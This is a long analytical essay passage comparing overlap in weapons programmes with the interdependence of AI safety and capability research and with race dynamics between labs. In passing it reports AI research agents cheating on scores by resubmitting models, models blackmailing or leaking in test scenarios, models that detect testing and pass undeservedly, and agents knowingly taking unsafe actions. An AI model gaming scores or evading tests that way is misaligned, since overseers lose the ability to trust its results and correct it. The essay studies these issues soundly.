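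Some large projects that began production before testing was complete failed, while others succeeded. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, describes the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, which entered production well before testing was complete. The tests then raised doubts about whether the gun worked, and the programme ended in 1985 after the Army had bought 146 of them. But the Army also approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing, and the missile met its main goals without a significant delay or increase in cost.

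### What larger samples show

Glass looked for a pattern in 14 major weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the armed forces. Glass measured overlap as the percentage of planned initial operational testing time that was scheduled after production approval.

Glass compared the overlap with two results. One was the cost per weapon as a multiple of the original estimate, adjusted for inflation forecasts and changes in the quantity ordered. The other was how much later than planned the first military unit could use the weapon, as a percentage of the originally planned development time.

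| Planned overlap | Programmes | Average overlap | Average unit cost, compared with plan | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 79% | 2.9 times | 49% |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 45% | 2.3 times | 71% |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 15% | 1.9 times | 59% |

Costs rose most in the programmes with the most overlap, but much of the difference comes from one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost 5.3 times its estimate. Without it, the other high-overlap programmes average 2.1 times their estimates, less than the medium-overlap average. The CH-47 helicopter had the same overlap as Copperhead, 67%, and cost only 1.4 times its estimate.

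Glass found a correlation of 0.38 between overlap and cost growth, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overlap therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in cost growth, and for almost none of the variation in delay. Glass gives the correlation with delay as 0.12, but the figures for the 14 weapons produce −0.12, so programmes with more overlap were, if anything, slightly less late. The CH-53 helicopter programme had the longest delay, 139%, although its plan included no overlap.

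These results are too uncertain to show that overlap is harmless. A straight line fitted to Glass's figures implies that going from no overlap to complete overlap raises the cost of each unit by about 145% of the original estimate. But with only 14 programmes, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% saving to a 367% increase.

Two other studies also found no clear relationship. In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed 62 programmes from the previous 37 years and found no correlation between overlap and whether a programme met its cost, schedule and performance goals. Glass could not check this because the board did not publish detailed data.

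Birchler and colleagues measured overlap with budgets instead of test dates. They calculated how much of a programme's research and development money fell in the same years as its production money. They began with 43 mature programmes and could use 28. They also had to correct for changes in the size of the order, because each unit tends to cost less as a factory gains experience. They assumed that the cost of unit number N is

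C(N) = T × N^b,

where T is roughly the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number that describes how fast costs fall. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^b. If that factor is 0.9, the tenth unit costs 90% of what the fifth did, and the twentieth costs 81%. They fitted this curve to each original estimate, worked out what the final quantity should have cost, and counted anything above that as growth.

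Neither the planned nor the actual overlap predicted cost growth. Birchler and colleagues also found no evidence for an ideal amount of overlap when they tested the common belief that a project can have too little as well as too much. In one comparison, programmes that planned little overlap did worse on production costs than those that planned a lot.

These studies have three weaknesses in common.

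The studies measure overlap crudely. Birchler's method counts it as overlap when a shipyard builds one ship while engineers design improvements for a ship ten years away. It misses the overlap when a ship depends on a radar still being developed under another programme's budget. Errors like these make a real relationship between overlap and outcomes harder to detect.

Glass and Birchler also left out cancelled programmes. DIVAD does not appear among Glass's 14 weapons because the Army never deployed it as planned. If overlap sometimes ruins a project, a sample that excludes cancelled programmes will make overlap look safer than it is. Birchler and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to mature programmes.

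The studies' most important weakness is that they compare each programme with its own plan. Suppose a project would take ten years in sequence, and its managers plan to finish in seven by overlapping the work. If they take nine, the delay counts as almost 30%, although the weapon arrives a year earlier than it would have in sequence. Glass suggested that the Pentagon draw up a second plan with minimal overlap for its most important concurrent programmes, so that analysts could compare the results with that plan.

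Changes in official policy provide another rough test. Glass describes how the Pentagon encouraged overlap in the 1960s and adopted a policy of "fly before buy" in 1969, and how its advisers recommended a return to overlap in 1977. Searle and Vickery cite a study of 197 programmes in which average cost growth stayed at about 20% through the reforms of 1960 to 1990. If overlap were the main cause of rising costs, these policy changes should have visibly affected cost growth, unless programmes took little notice of them.

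The statistics are good evidence that overlap does not usually ruin a project, but they provide little evidence about when it does. The research on evolution and sensitivity predicts that overlap will help when a design has settled and do harm when it is still changing, so a study that mixes the two kinds of project could easily find an average effect close to zero.

### The case against slow development

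Avoiding overlap doesn't make a project safe, because slow projects can also fail. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. The expected average time from a major programme's start to its first usable capability is now just over 12 years, compared with about 11 for the 43 programmes that have already reached that point. The 12-year average is likely to rise because it excludes six programmes, most of them long delayed, that have not yet set a new date.

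GAO blames much of this on "linear" development, in which officials fix the requirements, budget and schedule before design begins, and then measure success by how closely the programme follows them. Technology and enemies change in the meantime, so the finished weapon may be obsolete. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion developing a new control system for GPS satellites before cancelling it in April 2026. GAO had warned in 2019 that the developers were not acting on users' feedback and that the list of unresolved problems was growing.

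Delay also raises spending outside the programme. When the Air Force's new tanker aircraft came late, the service had to spend money to keep tankers flying that were 40 or 50 years old, which left less money and fewer engineers for the replacement.

These are strong criticisms of fixing a plan too early, but they are not an argument against gates. GAO complains that programmes pass their early reviews on paperwork and optimistic assumptions, so those reviews do not function as gates.

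A project can be both linear and concurrent. The frigate's requirements were fixed, as in GAO's linear programmes, but its builder started construction before the design was complete. The Navy therefore took on the risk of building early without the freedom to revise the requirements, which should come with that risk.

### Keeping immature technology out of the main project

Since 2018 the Pentagon has used a faster route for some urgent programmes, which is meant to produce a working prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies. GAO rates technologies on a nine-point readiness scale and normally treats them as mature at level 7, when engineers have demonstrated a prototype in the conditions where people will use it. Some of the 18 programmes began with technologies at level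 3 or 4.

Many of these programmes were not fast. Seven of the eight now on the route still need to develop their technologies further before they can deliver anything useful. A programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines is expected to take 14 years in total. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technologies and reached full production within five years.

GAO's figures can't separate the effect of starting with mature technology from the effect of having an easy task, because the two tend to go together. The F-15EX, for example, is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so it would probably have been an easy project under any rules.

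GAO recommends that programmes on the fast route start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The recommendation still allows some work to overlap. GAO studied companies known for innovative products and found that they design, test and prepare for production in cycles that often overlap. In the summary *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, Carson (2026), a GAO assistant director, credits this practice with getting products to market quickly.

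But these companies overlap only some kinds of work. They make frequent changes while the design exists mainly as computer models and prototypes, when rework is cheap. They stop changing a version's hardware before they prepare parts for production. They review the case for each product at least every six months, and they make their largest investments only after tests have confirmed the design. If a technology is not ready, they leave it for a later version.

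GAO told Congress in *Weapon Systems* (1990) that the Pentagon could no longer afford to develop and produce expensive advanced weapons at the same time without knowing early whether they worked. It has since become more critical of slow, sequential development, but it still objects to mass-producing an unproven design.

This is mostly good advice, but GAO chose the companies it studied because they were successful, so its evidence doesn't show how many others overlapped their work in the same way and failed. A phone company can also add a missing feature to next year's model, while the Navy will keep a ship for decades.

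The advice is hardest to follow when an immature technology and the rest of the system depend on each other. The Manhattan Project could not have perfected plutonium before designing a bomb around it, because the bomb's designers had to discover which of its properties mattered. Such a project can still build a prototype of the whole system and delay production, as the companies GAO studied did. Only a project that would lose its opportunity by waiting has a reason to build the factory at the same time.

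### Warning signs

Once a project has started building, its managers need ways to tell whether it started too soon. No study has tested how well the following signs predict failure, but each follows from how overlap goes wrong, and GAO's cases include examples of most of them.

Design changes should become less frequent as the work proceeds. If engineers make as many changes in the second year of construction as in the first, the design is not settling and the builders are working from guesses. According to Breaking Defense, frequent design changes are one reason the first 13 follow-on ships in the Navy's latest group of destroyers are now 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 a year earlier. Shortages of workers and parts also contributed, so managers should record the reason for each delay as well as its length.

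Retrofits are a later sign, since they begin only after the factory has built something wrong. Their total cost matters less than whether each new batch needs less repair than the last. A few repairs to the first units are normal, but if later batches need just as much work, production is running ahead of what the engineers know. Managers should then slow the line until the repair backlog shrinks.

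Managers should also be suspicious if nobody can say which technologies are immature. Eleven programmes on the Pentagon's fast route began without identifying their critical technologies. The Army designated a new infantry vehicle for the route in 2018 but did not identify its critical technologies until seven years later, when several proved immature. In an air-defence programme, the Army judged some technologies to be less mature than the contractors had reported. Contractors who want the next contract have a reason to overrate their own technology, so somebody else should check their ratings.

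A delivery date that stays fixed while the steps before it slip is the easiest sign to miss. In the past year, two of the programmes GAO examined officially delayed their first usable capability by about a year or more. Eight others delayed earlier steps, such as operational tests or production reviews. The Navy's official date for its new ballistic missile submarine has moved only six months, although the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule.

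When an early step slips but the final date stays fixed, managers have usually assumed that later work will go faster or removed some of it, and testing is easy to cut. The Air Force reduced the flight tests of a new hypersonic missile from seven to five, and its officials still told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin". If one test fails badly, they probably cannot finish the others in time. They want results from at least three flights before deciding whether to buy the missile in fiscal year 2027, so further delays would pressure them to decide with less evidence.

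## Whether safety work and capability work at AI labs depend on each other

An AI lab can defend building new models while it studies their safety by saying that the two kinds of work depend on each other. That means safety researchers need more capable models, and the people who build those models need the safety researchers' results. If only the first part is true, the lab has to defend the speed of its capability work on other grounds.

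### Whether safety researchers need more capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the first claim. The company, which makes the Claude models, said the need to do safety research on frontier models is a major reason it exists, and it gave four reasons for that need.

1. Many of the most serious problems may arise only in models that are close to human ability.

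2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge it. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles.

3. Researchers are mainly worried about future models, so they need to see how problems and methods change as models grow.

4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models can provide convincing evidence of it.

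The argument's premises are that some important failures and methods appear only above a certain level of capability, and that researchers cannot reproduce them in weaker models. It follows that safety researchers need models above that level, but not that they always need the newest one. Once a model argues well enough for debate to work, researchers can develop debate on that model for years. The third reason requires a range of models from small to large, most of which already exist.

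The first and fourth reasons do require the newest model. They are also the hardest to act on, because the more dangerous a failure is, the riskier it is to build a model that has it. Anthropic admitted facing a trade-off. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers with models far behind the frontier.

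Safety researchers can also need access to a frontier model without needing to build or release one. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the leading labs give their safety teams the latest models. A lab could give outside researchers the same access. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, makes the stronger claim that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, so falling behind on capability would damage both that access and the safety work.

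Recent evidence gives some support to the first reason. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put 21 models through fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to avoid these actions less often (correlation −0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several other benchmarks whose designers found that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though it did not verify their results.

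These studies show that some failures become more common as models improve, but not that older models lack those failures. If a failure grows gradually, researchers can study it in an older model and estimate how fast it is growing. They would have to wait for the new model only if the failure appeared suddenly. The correlation also may not hold in a larger sample. In the same study, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two other safety scores in seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

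### What automated researchers achieved with small models

A capable model can also help with safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. It covered ten failures that researchers can already measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
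| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, against its own information |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
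| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of a goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark's data.

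The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the average share of the gap closed, using a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 40%, 40% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 30% but a geometric mean of 25%, and the geometric mean is zero if a method makes no progress on one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

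The agents improved all ten behaviours, and their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods helped with almost every failure. Of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, 39 involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported none of those 39 as a success.

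Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change how well they did.

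The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone would raise it. The result shows that a long automated search can beat an expert's first attempt, at about $4 an hour against $150, but not that the agents are better researchers than people who can also experiment.

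The safety work in this experiment needed a strong model to do the research, but the models being studied could be small, with only about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The main experiments used only Opus 4.8 as the researcher, so they cannot show how much a weaker model would have achieved.

In another trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit used to measure the result. Even so, the trial is evidence against the idea that safety researchers must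 always wait for a more capable model.

The method also depends on a reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that much alignment research has no such score and is hard for people to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices, and a lab would wrongly believe that its next model was safe. More capable automated researchers might not help, because their mistakes might also be harder to find.

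### Whether model developers need safety results

The best support for the second claim is training from human feedback. A lab first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This model can continue almost any passage, but it works poorly as an assistant. If a user asks for a recipe, it may reply with a list of similar requests, because its training text includes such lists.

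To change this, the lab shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Finally, the lab adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

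Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model both more useful and better behaved, because people tend to prefer correct and relevant answers and the lab can tell them to reject harmful ones. Safety researchers have argued about whether this counts as safety work, since it also makes money. Anthropic says it counts, partly because later methods such as Constitutional AI would not have been possible without it.

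A capable model's bad behaviour can also prevent a lab from selling it. Suppose a lab builds an assistant that reads a company's email and pays its invoices. If the assistant obeys instructions hidden in a message, a stranger can tell it to pay a false invoice. The more the assistant can do, the more damage such an attack causes, and a sensible company will not buy it until the lab has made these attacks unlikely to succeed.

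Developers need safety results to release a model if customers will not use a badly behaved one and safety research provides the means to improve its behaviour. Both conditions are partly true. But a lab can train a larger model and use it internally before anyone has solved prompt injection. In the design structure matrix described earlier, this is at most a medium dependence, because developers need the result to finish their work but not to begin it.

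Customers also reject only the failures they notice, such as frequent insults. A model that deceives its users once in 100,000 conversations may still sell very well. Human feedback has the same weakness, because people can reward only what they can judge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models tuned for conversation were worse than untuned ones at matching their confidence to their accuracy, with an average increase in error of 11.5%.

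Where safety and capability work do depend on each other, safety work can speed up the release of a model that is still dangerous. Fixing the visible failures lets the lab release the model sooner, even if hidden failures remain.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

Asking whether safety and capability depend on each other would make little sense if they were the same thing. Ren and colleagues tested how far the benchmarks that researchers use for safety and for capability measure the same thing. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, such as reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

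They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to score as less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
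|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
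| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability. A lab could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". Sycophancy got worse with capability to almost the same extent in models with and without conversational tuning, so human feedback cannot fully explain that trend.

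The choice of formula can decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes this with accuracy. For a model that always gives confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

where lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and says so scores 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration alone.

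Later studies support the general finding but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They found that scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more with capability than with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is the only bias result reported in many recent commercial releases.

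Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when both used another AI model to grade answers than when both claimed to measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused nine measures from the *Safetywashing* data and found that many correlated little with each other, though the three sets of jailbreaks did correlate.

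Wang and colleagues found that the same benchmark can show a strong or weak link between safety and capability, depending on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model has to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when safe and unsafe records were weighted equally, but only 0.16 when only the safe records counted. On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

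None of these correlations shows what causes what. The labs with the most money may train the most capable models and also do the most safety training, which would make capability look better for safety than it is. But knowing whether a correlation is positive or negative still helps in deciding where to put effort. If a problem shrinks as models improve, safety researchers may not need to work on it. If it grows, capability work makes their job harder, and they need to know how fast. A correlation in either direction doesn't show that developers need safety results to make a model more capable.

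### Research that more people cannot speed up

Even if better models help safety researchers, building them sooner may leave those researchers worse off. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, objects to researchers who say their work advances capability but advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because it uses up time that some research cannot do without. The title refers to the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which Nick Bostrom named in 2002, according to Nielsen (2024) in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*.

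In Soares's example, aligning a very advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of work. 900 person-years of it can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people work on it.

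If the advanced system is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the research. If somebody brings the system forward by two years, the research will be a year short, even if the faster models let researchers finish all 900 person-years of the other work. Soares thinks that many people can share most of the work of observing how current models behave, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are almost entirely work that can be shared.

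Soares invented the numbers and says the real picture is more complicated. They show that a favourable ratio of safety progress to capability progress is not enough on its own, but not that any piece of the work takes 25 years. Readers of the post raised two good objections. Engineers can often divide work among many people, as they have in wartime, and the sequential part may itself need better models. For example, researchers can make sense of many components in large image-recognition networks but not in very small ones, so some theories of how networks function could not have started from the small ones.

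Other people doubt that safety research is harder to parallelize than capability research. A discussion thread, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, points to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the idea. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers speed up any field only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks. It adds that some steps in AI experiments must happen in order, so capability work is partly sequential too.

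That last point weakens Soares's argument less than it may seem to. If both kinds of work have a sequential part, the danger depends on which part takes longer, and nobody has measured either. Automated researchers might shorten both parts by thinking faster than people, rather than by being more numerous, but a lab that uses them for capability work first would lose that advantage.

There is also plenty of safety work left to do on existing models. Chen and colleagues found all ten of their failures in small open models, and in one set of runs on sycophancy the agents closed less than a third of the gap. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis*, agents in several benchmarks recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway, and better instructions typically cut unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. Astral Codex Ten quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that when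 models approach superhuman ability it might be best to pause and analyse them "down to minute detail".

Not every unsolved safety problem is necessarily worth working on. If misconceptions become rarer as models improve, for example, years spent removing them from old models would be wasted. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse. According to their results, these include sycophancy, jailbreaks and knowledge useful for weapons, all of which researchers can work on with existing models.

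### Which safety work needs which model

The answer to the first claim depends on the kind of safety work.

| Safety work | Model it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of what would make an AI system safe | None | The main difficulty is finding the right concepts |
| Checking what safety benchmarks measure | Many existing ones | Researchers must compare models of different ability |
| Reducing known failures, such as sycophancy | An older or smaller one, then a check on the newest | The failures are already present and measurable |
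| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | One capable enough to contain the structure in question | Very simple networks may have nothing similar to study |
| Automated safety research | A strong one as the researcher and often a weak one as the subject | The researcher has to propose and test methods |
| Testing a new model for dangerous behaviour | That model | Older models may not share its failures |

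Only the last of these always needs the newest model, and there would be nothing to test if the lab had not built that model. The need for such tests is a good reason to give safety researchers early access to a model, but it is not a reason to build the model.

A lab can still learn things from a frontier model that nobody could have learned otherwise, and some may be important. Safety work therefore does depend on capability work, though less than the lab's claim suggests. Developers need some safety results before they release a model but few before they train it, so the dependence is mainly one-way. Capability work depends on safety work to a smaller extent, through human feedback and customers' demands.

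This supports doing safety work alongside capability work. A safety team that waited for the developers to finish would wait indefinitely, because the developers always have another model to build. It would also miss the chance to fix problems during training.

But one-way dependence does not by itself support faster capability work. Safety researchers can start with the models they have, and a new model helps only if they can learn something from it that they couldn't learn from the old ones. If the lab doubles the pace of its releases, the researchers get twice as many models but have half as long to study each. A lab that wants to go faster needs a different argument, such as the danger of losing to a careless rival.

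### Whether results carry over to the next model

The case for doing safety and capability work concurrently also depends on how long safety results remain valid. According to the research on overlap, a later team can safely start early if the information it needs from the earlier team soon settles. A safety team starts from the lab's current model, which is never final while the lab keeps training new ones. If every new model invalidates what the team learned about the last, the team will have to keep redoing its work.

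A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a safety team produces one year's worth of results each year, and a share s of everything it has learned remains valid when a new model arrives. If a new model arrives every T years, the stock of valid results just before each arrival settles at

T / (1 − s).

| Share that carries over | New model every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
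|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 years' worth | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If a safe release requires four years' worth of valid results, a team whose results mostly carry over will eventually have enough at any of these speeds. A team whose results carry over at 50% will have enough only if the lab waits two years between models, and a team whose results don't carry over at all will never have enough at any of these speeds. The case for slowing down is stronger when less carries over. The calculation assumes that s stays the same at every speed, but s would probably fall if the lab used the extra time to make each model a larger advance over the last.

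The best direct evidence on s comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied the methods their agents had found to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement on the unseen benchmark persisted for all ten failures. This is encouraging, but new frontier models differ from old ones in more than size. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks, which frontier models usually go through. They also found that methods tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over well, so s depends partly on how carefully researchers do the work.

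Some conclusions about measurement have lasted. Desai and colleagues found the same main patterns in models released before and after October 2024. Benchmarks may become outdated faster. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct but now mostly reflect general ability, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need new selections of tasks as models improve.

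Past success at carrying results over from one model to the next may also be a poor guide to the most dangerous case. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if AI safety is nearly impossible, it might still look easy until very powerful systems exist. For example, a model that can tell when it is being tested could pass every test that worked on earlier models. Labs can at least measure s for known failures by repeating their earlier safety experiments on each new model and recording which results still hold. If that share starts to fall, the lab should give its safety team more time before the next model.

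## Whether AI labs face a deadline, and who sets it

A lab may argue that it has no time to wait, even if it cannot show that its safety researchers need fast capability work. But AI developers talk about several deadlines, and not all are reasons to hurry.

### Three deadlines

The rival deadline is the date by which a less careful developer would build very powerful AI if the lab did not build it first. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

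The influence deadline is the point at which a safety-minded lab has fallen so far behind that other labs no longer copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices AI developers make, and Anthropic hopes to improve those choices by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. A lab with poor models would attract fewer recruits and so have less influence of this kind. But the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a lab can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first. A lab can therefore keep its influence without leading, provided it does not fall too far behind.

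The automation deadline is the date when AI systems take over most AI research. Capability might then grow faster than people could understand or control, so the most important safety work has to be finished by that date. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies called such growth "a real risk" in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They added that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research.

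Suppose a lab needs 30 months to build a very powerful system and 30 months to finish its safety work. If a rival will have such a system in 24 months, the lab must do its capability work at least a quarter faster to be first. But if the lab's own models will take over its research in 24 months, its safety work will be six months late. Doing capability work a quarter faster would bring the takeover forward to about month 19 and make the safety work about 11 months late.

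A lab that faces both deadlines cannot meet them by changing only its own speed. If it slows down, it will lose to its rival unless the rival slows down too.

### How a race makes the teams less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how such a deadline arises. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is

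c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 2, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

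Take µ = 2 and e = 1, and suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All of them start at full safety. A team that lowers s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. In return it accepts an extra 1% risk of disaster if it wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so this costs 0.005 and the team gains nothing by cutting corners. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time and the cost is only 0.002, so they all cut corners. They stop at s = 0.4, where winning has become too dangerous to be worth any more risk, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the teams settle at

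s = µ / (en),

where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

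Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous here because the leader can see how small its lead is. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the second team can overtake it by dropping to just under 0.5. That gives the second team about a 50% chance of success, which is better than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. If the leader chooses 0.6, the second team would have to drop to 0.3 to win, and it gets 0.3 by losing as well, so it has no reason to try. The leader can therefore afford a safety of

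s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead. When µ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams but only 0.33 with five.

However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners on safety.

The percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, that only one team wins, and that safety always slows teams down. In practice, some safety work helps a lab release its AI model sooner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all the competitors equally. If most of the harm fell on people outside the labs, the teams would have even less reason to be careful than they do in the model.

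But the model does show how each lab can face a real deadline that exists only because of the others. Every team would take full safety precautions if the rest did, since each would still have the same chance of winning and nobody would cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging, and could then agree to take more precautions than they would alone.

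The model's finding about information is a reason not to publish more about who is ahead, but it is not a reason to oppose inspections. The teams in the model have no agreement to check, whereas labs that had promised to slow down would need to know whether the others were keeping the promise.

### Whether racing is in a lab's own interest

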